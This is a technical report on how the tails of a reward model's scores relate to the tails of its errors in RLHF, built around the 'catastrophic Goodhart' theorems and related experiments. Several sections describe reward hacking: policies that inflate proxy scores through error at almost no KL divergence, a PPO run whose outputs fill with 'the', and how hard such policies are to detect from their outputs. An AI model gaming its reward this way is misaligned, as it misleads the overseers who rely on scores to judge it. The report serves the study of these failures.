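# What a reward model's scores can reveal about the tail of its errors

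## What is reward error, and why does its tail matter?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that estimates how good the response is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model learns to write responses that score well. Every reward model makes errors, and some of the resulting harm depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large overestimates occur. Nobody can observe the errors directly, so the question is how much the scores can reveal about them.

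### How a reward model gets its scores

People can compare two responses more easily than they can write an ideal one, and reward models learn from such comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, then ties each choice to an unobserved reward r:

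P(response 1 beats response 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Training adjusts the network so that substituting its scores for r makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The network is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Nothing in that layer limits the number, so *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) treats the score as unbounded.

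The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and the zero of the scale is arbitrary. With a gap of 1, the formula predicts that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and with a gap of 5, 99.3% of the time. Beyond that, the probability barely rises. It is almost 100% whether the gap is 10 or 1,000, so the comparisons hardly constrain how high the score of a very good-looking response may go. Optimisation pushes towards the top of the scale, where the data constrain the scores least.

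Write U for the score of an output, V for its true utility in the same units, and X for the error. Then

U = V + X

This equation holds for every reward model because it defines the error as the score minus the utility. The error need not average zero or be unrelated to the utility. It need not even be random, since a given response may get the same overestimate every time. Scores, utilities and errors each have a distribution because responses are sampled at random from the base policy, the language model before optimisation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, attribute the errors to insufficient data and human biases, among other causes.

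### Heavy tails, light tails and KL divergence

The upper tail of X is the probability P(X > t) as t grows. A heavy tail falls more slowly than every exponential, meaning that exp(at) · P(X > t) goes to infinity for any a > 0. A light tail falls at least as fast as some exponential. For example, the power law P(X > t) = t⁻³, for t above 1, is heavy, while the standard normal distribution, whose tail falls roughly as exp(−t²/2), is light. Going from t = 10 to t = 20 divides the power law's tail probability by 8 and the normal's by more than 10⁶⁵. Some statisticians use "heavy-tailed" only for distributions with infinite variance, but the definition here also includes some with finite variance, such as the lognormal.

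Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an optimised policy π has moved from the base policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)), summed over all outputs y

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical. Each log ratio counts in proportion to how often the new policy produces the output, and this weighting has a consequence on which everything below depends. Suppose a policy raises the total probability of some set of outputs from q to p and leaves relative probabilities inside and outside the set alone. The divergence is then

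p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If p is small, even an enormous ratio p/q costs little.

### Why the tail matters under a KL penalty

RLHF usually maximises E[U] − β KL(π‖π₀), the expected score minus a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence from the base policy π₀. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the base policy and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The hope is that the reward model's errors stay small enough to do no harm near the base policy, where it had its training data.

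A simple policy shows how this hope depends on the tail. The policy samples from the base policy until a response scores above t, then outputs that response. Its expected score exceeds t, and its divergence from the base policy is log(1/P(U > t)). If the score has the tail t⁻³, the objective is at least t − 3β log t, which grows without limit as t rises, for any β. If the tail is exp(−t), the same bound is (1 − β)t, which grows with t only if β < 1. For a standard normal score, the bound is roughly t − βt²/2, which peaks and then falls.

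The exact result is that the best attainable value of the objective is

β log E[exp(U/β)]

with the expectation taken under the base policy. To see why, let Z = E[exp(U/β)] and let π̂ be the policy that multiplies each output's base probability by exp(U/β)/Z. For every policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π̂). A divergence is never negative, so no policy beats β log Z, and π̂ attains it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof for a finite set of outputs. The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects π̂ with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and with control theory from the 2000s, and notes that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

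Under a heavy tail, the formula gives an infinite best value for every β. Under a light tail, the best value is finite once β is large enough. The heavy-tailed case follows because E[exp(aU)] is at least exp(at) · P(U > t) for any t, and this lower bound is unbounded in t. Under a light tail, P(U > t) is at most C exp(−bt) for some positive constants C and b, so the expectation is finite whenever β exceeds 1/b. For an exponential score with mean 1 and β = 2, the best value is about 1.4. For a standard normal score it is 1/(2β), which is finite for every β.

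Infinity is an idealisation here, because a language model with a limited context window has finitely many possible outputs. Its scores therefore have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a score effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. Such a score can still cause the same problem in practice. If the t⁻³ law holds well past 1,000, then at β = 1 the crude policy with t = 1,000 achieves more than 979 after subtracting a KL penalty of about 21 nats.

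### High scores at almost no divergence

An infinite optimum alone does not show whether a high-scoring policy must be far from the base policy, where a monitor of the divergence would catch it. The first theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that it need not be. If a distribution is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, another distribution exists with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small divergence from the first.

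To prove this, we construct the second distribution. We shift the scale so that the base mean is zero, then pick a desired rise in the mean, c, and a threshold t larger than c. We multiply all the probability above t by one factor so that it totals c/t, and multiply the rest by another so that the total stays 1. This moves a probability of about c/t from values that average below zero to values above t, so the mean rises by at least c − t · P(U > t). Because the base mean is finite, t · P(U > t) goes to zero as t grows, so the rise is at least c in the limit.

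The part of the KL divergence from below t goes to zero as t grows. The part from above t is at most (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)). A heavy tail means that, for any a > 0, log(1/P(U > t)) is smaller than a·t once t is large enough, so the part from above t is then less than a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the total KL divergence goes to zero while the gain stays at c or more.

Suppose again that P(U > t) = t⁻³. Under the base policy, the probability of a score above 1,000 is one in a billion, and the average score there is 1,500. Raising that probability to 1% adds about 15 to the mean. The KL divergence from the base policy is then 0.01 × log(10⁷), or 0.16 nats, minus about 0.01 because the probability of lower scores shrinks, which leaves about 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of a score above a million to 0.001% gives the same gain with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. With an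 exponential tail, the same gain isn't possible at such a small divergence, as the table shows.

| Tail of the score | Threshold t | New probability above t | Rise in mean score | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| t⁻³ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| exp(−t) | 1,000 | 1.5% | 15 | 15 |
| exp(−t) | 1,000,000 | 0.0015% | 15 | 15 |

With a normal tail the cost would even grow with t, into the thousands of nats at the first threshold.

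The construction so far applies to distributions over numbers, but a language model produces text token by token. Theorem 3 of the same paper extends it to language models. The extended construction raises the probability of every complete response scoring above t by one common factor and lowers the probability of every other response by another. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the two distributions over responses equals the divergence between the two distributions over scores. The new distribution over responses determines the probability of each next token given the text so far. These probabilities form a valid policy because, in RLHF, the text so far determines the state and the finished text alone determines the score. The divergence over a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so the divergence at a single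 token cannot exceed the total.

What happens to true utility? Theorem 2 covers the case in which V is light-tailed: a bounded divergence then bounds the mean of V, and as the divergence goes to zero the mean returns to its base value. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives a short reason for the upper limit. With the base mean of V set to zero, it states that for any λ > 0

E[V under π] ≤ (1/λ) · (log E[exp(λV) under π₀] + KL(π‖π₀))

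If the tail is light, the first term is finite for small λ, and even after division by λ it goes to zero as λ shrinks. The second term also goes to zero if λ shrinks more slowly than the divergence, for example as the square root of the divergence. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses this inequality for rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For these rewards, Mroueh shows that no policy can raise the mean by more than √(2σ² KL), where σ plays the role of the standard deviation. In the example, the mean of a normally distributed utility with standard deviation 1 could rise by at most 0.55 at the first threshold and 0.024 at the second, while the score rises by 15 at both.

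Together, the theorems describe what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The policy's score is very high, its divergence from the base policy is close to zero, and its utility is no better than the base policy's. Such a policy is also hard to recognise from its outputs. With the threshold at a million, it behaves like the base policy except in one response out of 100,000, so someone who read 10,000 responses would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing odd. The problem might be noticed sooner in the training logs, since an ordinary learning algorithm has to sample the odd responses before it can favour them, and a score of a million stands out.

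### Whether training would get there

The theorems prove that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed penalty rate, score and divergence both go to infinity, in which case utility may rise as well. They worry more about training that caps the divergence or steers it to a fixed target, a common practice in which the software adjusts β as it runs.

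The argument for this worry uses a toy model in which a policy has three settings: the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it produces an extreme overestimate, and how extreme the overestimate is. The expected score is roughly quality plus frequency times severity. Raising severity increases divergence, so frequency or quality must fall to keep the total divergence fixed. Once severity is large, even a small cut in frequency lowers the score much more than a cut in quality does, so quality falls first. This is a plausible account of the incentives, but a real training run might not follow it.

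The researchers also tested this by training Pythia 1B, a small open language model, using PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and a reward model derived from the same network. They treated the reward model's score as the true utility. The proxy reward was that score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error that grew with the number of times the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near 0.5. Responses could run to 256 tokens, and the researchers did not clip the rewards. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the" than usual. Later its responses filled up with the word, and the proxy reward passed 10⁹.

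So an ordinary PPO set-up with a modest divergence target can find a heavy tail and ruin its outputs by exploiting it. The error was easy to find, though, because "the" is one of the most common words in English and each extra one raised the reward, so the algorithm had a path to follow from the first step. There may be no such path to the rare overestimates of a learned reward model. Kwa and colleagues note that the result depends on the settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

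A later set of runs varied the tail while keeping the ranking of responses fixed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model whose scores they raised to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10, keeping the sign. A stronger reward model, not used in training, stood in for true utility. Under a KL penalty and the higher powers, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, but the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily, largely prevented the collapse. Because the ranking was fixed, the damage came from the spacing of the scores. But the collapse occurred as the divergence grew, whereas the theorems concern failure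 at almost zero divergence. The runs therefore support the claim that heavy tails worsen over-optimisation more strongly than the claim that policies of the kind in Theorem 3 arise in practice.

### What the theorems need, and what they leave open

The theorems derive catastrophic Goodhart from the premises that the score is heavy-tailed and utility is light-tailed. Neither premise concerns the error directly, and the error and utility may depend on each other in any way. If utility is also heavy-tailed, a small divergence no longer limits it, and the responses with extreme scores might really be extremely good.

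The first premise is about the score U, the only quantity people can observe. Theorem 2 applies to any light-tailed quantity, including the score. If U is light-tailed under the base policy, a policy that barely diverges from it can gain almost no score, so catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur. We can conclude this without knowing anything about the error.

This assurance is narrow, however. A policy that has moved a moderate distance from the base policy can still raise its score entirely through error, while utility stays flat or falls. Ruling that out requires a result showing that utility will rise. Kwa and colleagues prove such results, but their premises include that the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, so a light-tailed score is not enough. Researchers can sample only scores, so they try to infer the tail of the error from the tail of the score. Kwa and colleagues do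 this too, and regard a light-tailed score as a strong indication that the error is also light-tailed.

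## When does the tail of the score fix the tail of the error?

Inferring the error's tail from the score's is sometimes justified, depending on true utility. An extremely high score may be deserved and so involve little error, while a large error can hide behind an unremarkable score if the response is terrible. The inequalities below, which link the tails of score, utility and error, are short derivations from the definition X = U − V, not published theorems. They hold for any distribution of outputs, as long as all three quantities refer to the same outputs.

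### When utility has a limit

Suppose that no response is worth more than b. A response that scores above t + b must then have an error above t, because utility accounts for at most b of its score. So

P(X > t) ≥ P(U > t + b)

If the score is heavy-tailed, the error is too, because moving a heavy tail along by a constant leaves it heavy.

Now suppose instead that no response is worth less than a. A response with an error above t must then score above t + a, so

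P(X > t) ≤ P(U > t + a)

If the score is heavy-tailed and there is a limit on how good a response can be, the error is heavy-tailed too. A light-tailed score implies a light-tailed error, provided there is a limit on how bad a response can be. Neither argument assumes that utility and error are independent.

For example, suppose utility lies between a = 0 and b = 10, and one response in 10,000 scores above 15, so P(U > 15) = 0.0001. Then the probability of an error above 15 is at most 0.0001. The probability of an error above 5 is at least 0.0001, because a response that scores above 15 has an error of more than 5 even if its utility is 10.

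The range of utility matters more for some tails than for others. If P(U > t) = t⁻³ and utility lies between 0 and 10, then P(X > 100) lies between 110⁻³ and 100⁻³, and the lower bound is only 25% below the upper one. If P(U > t) = exp(−t), the bounds on P(X > t) differ by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, at every t. The error is still light-tailed, with the same exponential rate as the score, but the probability that it exceeds any given threshold remains very uncertain.

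Some methods already use the tail of the score to set how heavily they rely on the score. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, study ways of choosing among several responses to a prompt. The simplest, best-of-N, draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Their method estimates the tail of the scores for each prompt, stays close to best-of-N when the tail is light, and chooses more cautiously when it is heavy. They assume that true reward lies between 0 and some maximum.

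With that assumption, a heavy-tailed score would imply a heavy-tailed error. But the analysis first rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, and "heavy tail" then means that many responses score close to the maximum. On that scale the score, the utility and the error are all bounded, so none is heavy-tailed in this report's sense. The size of the error is a separate term in the analysis. The method did better than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tasks, which is evidence that the shape of the scores helps with the choice, but not that it measures the error.

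### When utility is only light-tailed

A strict limit on utility is more than either conclusion needs. Write the lower tail of utility as P(V ≤ −t) for growing t, and call it light if it falls at least as fast as some exponential. If an error exceeds t, either the score exceeds t/2 or utility is at most −t/2, since otherwise their difference would be less than t. Hence

P(X > t) ≤ P(U > t/2) + P(V ≤ −t/2)

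If the score has a light upper tail and utility has a light lower tail, both terms on the right fall exponentially, so the error is light-tailed.

The same argument applied to U = V + X gives

P(U > t) ≤ P(X > t/2) + P(V ≥ t/2)

Here, if the score is heavy-tailed and utility has a light upper tail, the error must be heavy-tailed. As t grows, the probability that the score exceeds t falls more slowly than every exponential. Utility's upper tail does not, so for large t the error must account for the remaining probability.

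Without further assumptions, splitting the threshold in half gives nearly the best possible bound. Suppose a reward model has learned the right quantity with the wrong sign, so that U = −V, and U has the tail exp(−t). The error is then 2U, and it exceeds 20 with probability exp(−10), or about 0.000045. The inequality gives an upper limit of twice that. If score and utility had the same distributions but were independent, the probability would be 21 × exp(−20), about a thousand times smaller. The error is light-tailed in both cases, but dependence can make large errors much more common.

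Kwa and colleagues present catastrophic Goodhart as a result about heavy-tailed error, although their theorems start from a heavy-tailed score. If utility is light-tailed in both directions, the two versions are equivalent, because the score is heavy-tailed exactly when the error is. If only the upper tail of utility is light, a heavy-tailed score still implies a heavy-tailed error, but the score's upper tail may be light even when the error is heavy-tailed.

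### When error and utility are independent

Independence makes one of the two conclusions much easier to reach. Choose any level m that utility reaches with positive probability. If V is at least m and X exceeds t − m, then the score exceeds t. Under independence the probability of both is a product, so

P(U > t) ≥ P(V ≥ m) · P(X > t − m)

Let m be the median of utility, so that P(V ≥ m) is at least one half. Then P(X > s) is at most 2 · P(U > s + m), so a light-tailed score implies a light-tailed error whatever the distribution of utility. For instance, if the median utility is 3 and P(U > 15) = 0.0001, the probability of an error above 12 is at most 0.0002. The bound holds even if utility has no lower limit and a very heavy lower tail, because independent overestimates occur on ordinary responses as well as terrible ones, and a huge overestimate of an ordinary response produces a huge score.

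Kwa and colleagues write that real reward models seem to violate full independence, but a weaker condition is enough. Suppose that, however large s is, at least 1% of the responses with errors above s have a utility of at least m. Then P(X > s) is at most 100 · P(U > s + m). This bound is looser, but a light-tailed score still implies a light-tailed error.

If utility and error are independent, a heavy-tailed score implies that at least one of them is heavy-tailed, but it could be either. Suppose one has the power-law tail t⁻³ and the other is standard normal. The score has the same distribution whichever is which. But a response that scores 1,000 almost certainly has a utility within a few units of 1,000 if utility follows the power law, and within a few units of zero if the error does.

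The consequences of selecting for high scores differ just as sharply. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum under other names, with a measure equal to a goal plus a discrepancy. For most of the paper, they assume that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. They prove that if the discrepancy has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure, so further selection tends to lower the goal.

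Collecting more scores would not help to tell the two cases apart, because both produce the same scores. That would require measuring how good some of the high-scoring responses really are. *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes the same trade-off, since its own estimate of how utility relates to score rank requires labelled outcomes, while methods based on the score's tail do not.

### When the scores look normal

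If a reward model's scores are exactly normal and its error is independent of the true utility, we can learn more about the error than that its tail is light. When the sum of two independent, non-constant random variables is exactly normal, each of them is normal. The entry *Lévy-Cramér theorem* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics credits Paul Lévy with stating this in 1935 and Harald Cramér with proving it in 1936. The error in such a score is therefore normal, unless it is constant. Its variance is at most the variance of the score, but the theorem does not determine whether error accounts for 1% of the score's variance or 99%.

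The proof can start by applying the product inequality above to both tails of V and X, which shows that these tails fall at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. Therefore E[exp(zX)] and E[exp(zV)] exist for every complex number z and grow no faster than exp(c|z|²) for some constant c. Their product is E[exp(zU)]. When the score U is normal, this product is the exponential of a quadratic, which is never zero, so neither factor is ever zero. By a theorem of Hadamard, a function with no zeros and such limited growth is the exponential of a polynomial of degree at most two. X and V must therefore each be normal or constant, since only those distributions have this form. Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2015), in *Regularized Distributions and Entropic Stability of Cramer's Characterization of the Normal Law*, remark that nobody had found a proof of the general theorem without complex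 analysis.

Real scores are at best approximately normal, and then the conclusion becomes very weak. Bobkov and colleagues give a bound due to the mathematician Sapogov for two independent variables with mean 0 and variance 1. If the cumulative distribution function of their sum is everywhere within ε of the normal one, the function of each variable is within

C / √(log(1/ε))

of the normal one, where C is a fixed constant. To halve this bound, we have to replace ε by its fourth power. Mahvari and Kramer (2022), in *Stability of Bernstein's Theorem and Soft Doubling for Vector Gaussian Channels*, note that this dependence on ε is the best possible in general.

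A sample of 10,000 scores determines their cumulative distribution function to within about 0.014 at 95% confidence. Halving Sapogov's bound from its value at that precision would take more than 10¹⁵ scores.

The problem gets worse under a stricter measure of closeness. Bobkov and colleagues report that the sum of two independent variables, each with variance 1, can be arbitrarily close to a normal distribution in KL divergence while each variable stays at least a fixed total variation distance from every normal distribution. Total variation is sensitive to small irregularities that a cumulative distribution function smooths out.

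A good fit to a normal curve over most of the range does not show that the score is light-tailed, which the conclusion about the error requires. Suppose utility is standard normal, and an independent error is also standard normal, except that with probability one in a million it comes from the power law t⁻³. The score's cumulative distribution function is then within one millionth of a normal one, yet both the score and the error are heavy-tailed. A sample of 10,000 scores has a 1% chance of containing at least one of the unusual errors.

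### Which conclusions follow

The table lists each conclusion with the assumption behind it. "Only" means nothing else is known about utility or how it relates to the error.

| Inference | Assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed score, so heavy-tailed error | Utility has an upper limit or a light upper tail | Follows |
| Heavy-tailed score, so heavy-tailed error | Only that utility has a lower limit | Does not follow: a perfect reward model for heavy-tailed utility has no error |
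| Heavy-tailed score, so heavy-tailed error | Only that utility and error are independent | Does not follow: utility may be the heavy-tailed part |
| Light-tailed score, so light-tailed error | Utility has a lower limit or a light lower tail | Follows |
| Light-tailed score, so light-tailed error | Utility and error are independent | Follows for any utility |
| Light-tailed score, so light-tailed error | Only that utility has an upper limit | Does not follow: the score may saturate on disasters |
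| Normal score, so normal or constant error | Exact normality, and utility and error are independent | Follows |

### A score that saturates on disasters

An example shows how a light-tailed score can go with a heavy-tailed error. Let Z follow the power law P(Z > z) = z⁻³ for z above 1, and let utility be V = −Z. Most responses are then worth between −1 and −2, but a few are disasters, and one in a billion is worth less than −1,000. Let the reward model be exactly right down to −5 and give every worse response a score of −5:

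U = max(V, −5)

Every score lies between −5 and −1, so the score is light-tailed. The error is zero for responses worth at least −5 and Z − 5 for the rest, so P(X > t) = (t + 5)⁻³ and the error is heavy-tailed.

By ordinary standards this is an excellent reward model. It makes no error on 99.2% of responses, and its average error is 0.02. It never ranks a worse response above a better one. It fails to rank the better one higher only when both are worth less than −5, which happens in about one in 15,600 random pairs.

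Training on comparisons could plausibly produce something similar. Annotators' choices barely change once the gap in reward is large, so comparing a bad response with ordinary ones reveals little about whether it is worth −10 or −1,000. Comparing two very bad responses would be more informative, but such pairs are rare in a sample from the base policy.

Developers can also cause saturation deliberately by clipping the score to a fixed range. If every score lies between −k and k, then

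P(V < −t − k) ≤ P(X > t) ≤ P(V < −t + k)

After the score is clipped, the upper tail of the error is the lower tail of utility, shifted by at most k. The score's light tail is a result of the clipping, so it is not evidence about the error.

Such an error would do little harm in the example, because the large errors occur at the lowest scores and an optimiser of the score moves away from those. Even best-of-2 lowers the chance of a response worth less than −5 from 0.8% to 0.0064%, because both draws would have to be that bad. The highest score also goes to the response with the highest utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case in which the discrepancy has its thickest tail where the goal is most negative. Disasters then dominate the highest values of the measure, and the expected goal among those values goes to minus infinity as selection becomes stricter. Under saturation,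 by contrast, the overestimate raises a disaster's score only to the bottom of the ordinary range.

The remaining danger is that the score penalises disasters too little. Suppose a change in the policy turns 1% of responses into disasters worth −1,000 and improves the others by 0.1 on average. The mean score rises by about 0.06, while mean utility falls by nearly 10. An optimiser would produce the improvement without the disasters if it could, but if the two come together, it would produce both. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is its profits and losses. If its developers clip that reward, the agent has no incentive to take huge losses into account.

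A KL penalty offers little protection here, because mean utility can fall a long way at a small divergence. Raising the probability of a utility below −1,000 from one in a billion to 1% gives a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats, as in the earlier power-law example. It lowers mean utility by about 15 and the mean score by less than 0.04. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that when utility is heavy-tailed, its mean could even go to minus infinity. Training against this score would not favor such a policy, since it scores slightly worse. But if a policy drifted there for some other reason, neither the score nor the penalty would do much to correct it.

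### How unusual is the exception?

Kwa and colleagues accept in a footnote that the score could be light-tailed while error and utility are both heavy-tailed, so they do not claim that a light-tailed score proves a light-tailed error. They call this case "unusual" and do not expect it in practice.

The footnote describes the exception too narrowly. The paper's definition of a heavy tail, like the one used here, concerns only the upper tail. By that definition, the utility in the saturation example is light-tailed, because it never exceeds −1. So the exception requires utility to have a heavy lower tail, not a heavy upper one.

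The exception also requires utility and error to be dependent, since under independence a light-tailed score always implies a light-tailed error. Because the score is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a score above s/10 becomes much rarer than an error above s as s grows. When s is large, almost all responses with errors above s must therefore score below s/10, which puts their utility below −0.9s. The same argument works with any small fraction in place of one tenth. So in every case of the exception, nearly all of the largest overestimates are of disastrous responses, whose utility is about as far below zero as the error is above it and whose scores are low or unremarkable by comparison.

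The error is defined as the score minus the utility, so when a reward model gives an unremarkable score to a disaster, a huge positive error automatically cancels the hugely negative utility almost exactly. This would be a remarkable coincidence if separate processes produced the error and the utility, but here it follows from the definition. It can happen even if the reward model doesn't saturate. Suppose the score is standard normal and independent of utility, and utility has a power-law lower tail. The error is then heavy-tailed, even though the score is normal.

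So independence cannot be the reason to call the exception unusual, especially as Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds. A better reason would be that disasters are rare enough. If the score is light-tailed in both directions, the error has a heavy upper tail exactly when utility has a heavy lower tail. One half of this follows from the half-splitting inequality for X. The other half follows from

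P(V ≤ −2t) ≤ P(X ≥ t) + P(U ≤ −t)

which holds because a utility of −2t or less requires either an error of at least t or a score of at most −t. For a score with two light tails, then, the tail of the error depends entirely on how often the base policy produces responses that are far worse than usual, and by how much.

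## Is it reasonable to assume that true utility is bounded?

An upper limit on utility lets us infer a heavy-tailed error from a heavy-tailed score, and a lower limit lets us infer a light-tailed error from a light-tailed score. The two limits need separate arguments because a task can have one without the other.

### Tasks with natural limits

The case for a bound is clearest for tasks with right and wrong answers. If a correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, utility cannot go above 1 or below 0, however well written the answer is. Rating scales have limits too, since a rater who marks helpfulness from 1 to 5 cannot record that a response deserves 50.

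Recent theory about best-of-N usually assumes that true utility is bounded. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume that the true reward lies between 0 and a maximum. Their examples include the correctness of a mathematical proof, success on a set of software tests and the helpfulness of a chat response. They also assume that the score lies in the same interval, so the error cannot exceed the maximum or be heavy-tailed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) states its main theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, and *Whether or Where?* also assumes a fixed minimum and maximum.

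These modelling assumptions suit some of the examples better than others. A proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof, so its verdict is bounded by definition, but the helpfulness of advice has no comparable limit.

Assuming that utility is bounded affects the results. *Whether or Where?* simulated best-of-N with up to 512 draws, combining nine kinds of error with six levels of correlation between score and utility. Utility clearly peaked and then fell as N grew in 24 of the 54 combinations when it was uniform between two limits, in 28 when it was right-or-wrong, and in 17 when it was normally distributed, which has no limits. Without an upper limit, some of the highest scores belong to responses that really are exceptionally good.

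Unbounded utility can still be light-tailed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses best-of-N with a normally distributed true reward. In that case, even a perfect selector gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations on average, which is 3.7 for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million. Light tails are enough for both inferences, and they are easier to defend than strict bounds because they require only that extreme quality becomes rare fast enough, not that a best or worst possible response exists.

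### Tasks without an upper limit

For some tasks, true utility may not even be light-tailed. Stock trading is one, because financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues note that heavy tails are common in real-world applications. If a model proposes research projects, most proposals may be worth little and a few may be worth more than all the others combined, so heavy-tailed scores for the proposals could be accurate.

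Utility can have a lower limit without an upper one, or the reverse. An investor who buys shares without borrowing can lose only what she paid, but her gain has no obvious limit. A model that answers questions about medicines can at best give the right answer, but at worst it can contribute to many deaths. For the investor, a light-tailed score would imply a light-tailed error, while the heavy tail of a heavy-tailed score could come from either the utility or the error. For the medical model, only a heavy-tailed score would be informative about the error, unless we knew something else about the model's worst answers.

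In a forum discussion of the catastrophic Goodhart theorems, Kwa wrote that he expected error to be heavy-tailed, and heavier-tailed than utility. He argued that most metrics work only because people improve them after noticing that they have stopped tracking what matters, and that reward hacking in reinforcement learning often reaches very high values. He allowed that errors might be smaller than utility if the reward model were as capable as the policy and kept receiving new data. A commenter expected both utility and error to be extremely heavy-tailed, to about the same degree, and concluded that optimisation could then have almost any outcome.

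Neither Kwa nor the commenter offered measurements. If Kwa is right, a heavy-tailed score still points to a heavy-tailed error even without a limit on utility, but if the commenter is right, the score's tail could come from either utility or the error.

### How bad are a model's worst answers?

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) provides some evidence about the lower tail. It put 10,000 factual questions to each of 21 open-weight language models. The questions covered eight domains, including law, biology and finance, and ranged from easy facts to traps meant to elicit confident fabrication. Language models rated the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated) in steps of 0.5. Two models normally judged each answer, with a third to settle large disagreements, and no model judged its own answers.

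Wang fitted five families of distributions to each model's non-zero ratings. The best fit was a stretched exponential for 13 models, a truncated power law for four and an exponential for four. Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal was the best fit for any model. Wang calls a severity distribution heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than an exponential over the rating scale, and he counts the 17 non-exponential fits as heavy-tailed by this definition. He accepts that a scale with only eight positive levels cannot support a claim about the tail beyond it.

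You can't always tell from a distribution family's name whether its tail is heavy or light. A stretched exponential has the tail exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), which is heavy if k is below 1 and light otherwise. A truncated power law stops behaving like a power law at large values, so it is light-tailed in the strict sense.

Comparing models is more informative. Wang describes the upper range of each model's error severity with a slope b, where each extra point of severity makes errors 10ᵇ times rarer. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of the questions, but their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122, so an extra point made errors about 4.5 times rarer for the first model and 13 times rarer for the second. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but 95% confidence intervals for b that did not overlap. A model's error rate is therefore a poor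 guide to how often it makes its worst errors.

Those figures use ratings calibrated to human judgement, and the language-model ratings alone gave 31 such pairs. Three human raters also rated 519 answers from 15 models. Their averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The slopes from human and machine ratings ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89.

Other checks went less well. When Wang merged the scale's nine levels into seven, the new ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original, and with five levels the correlation was 0.16. Wang also used the slopes on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. Errors at every level of severity were more frequent on hard questions, so measuring the tail on easy ones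 would have made severe errors seem rarer than they were on hard ones.

These ratings are an imperfect stand-in for utility because the top rating, 4, marks a confident fabrication whatever its consequences. An invented birthplace in a quiz and an invented dose in a medical answer could both get a 4. Wang chose to give the scale a maximum, so that maximum is not evidence that harm has one.

Everything depends on how much harm each point represents. Wang took the slope b from seismology, where it describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer with magnitude. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale. If harm also grew tenfold with each point of severity S, then harm would be H = 10^S, and

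P(S ≥ m) ∝ 10^(−bm) would imply P(H ≥ h) ∝ h^(−b)

If the rating is a logarithm of harm, harm follows a power law, and with a slope of 0.655 its mean would be infinite if the tail continued past the end of the scale. If harm is instead proportional to the rating, the same data give an exponential tail, which is light. Wang argues that the consequences of a wrong date and a fabricated court ruling differ by orders of magnitude, which favours the logarithmic reading, but he measured the ratings and not the consequences.

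### The tail depends on the scale

Reward models have a similar ambiguity, because comparisons leave much of their scale undetermined. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that the scores for each prompt can include their own arbitrary constant. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for just one prompt changes no predicted preference.

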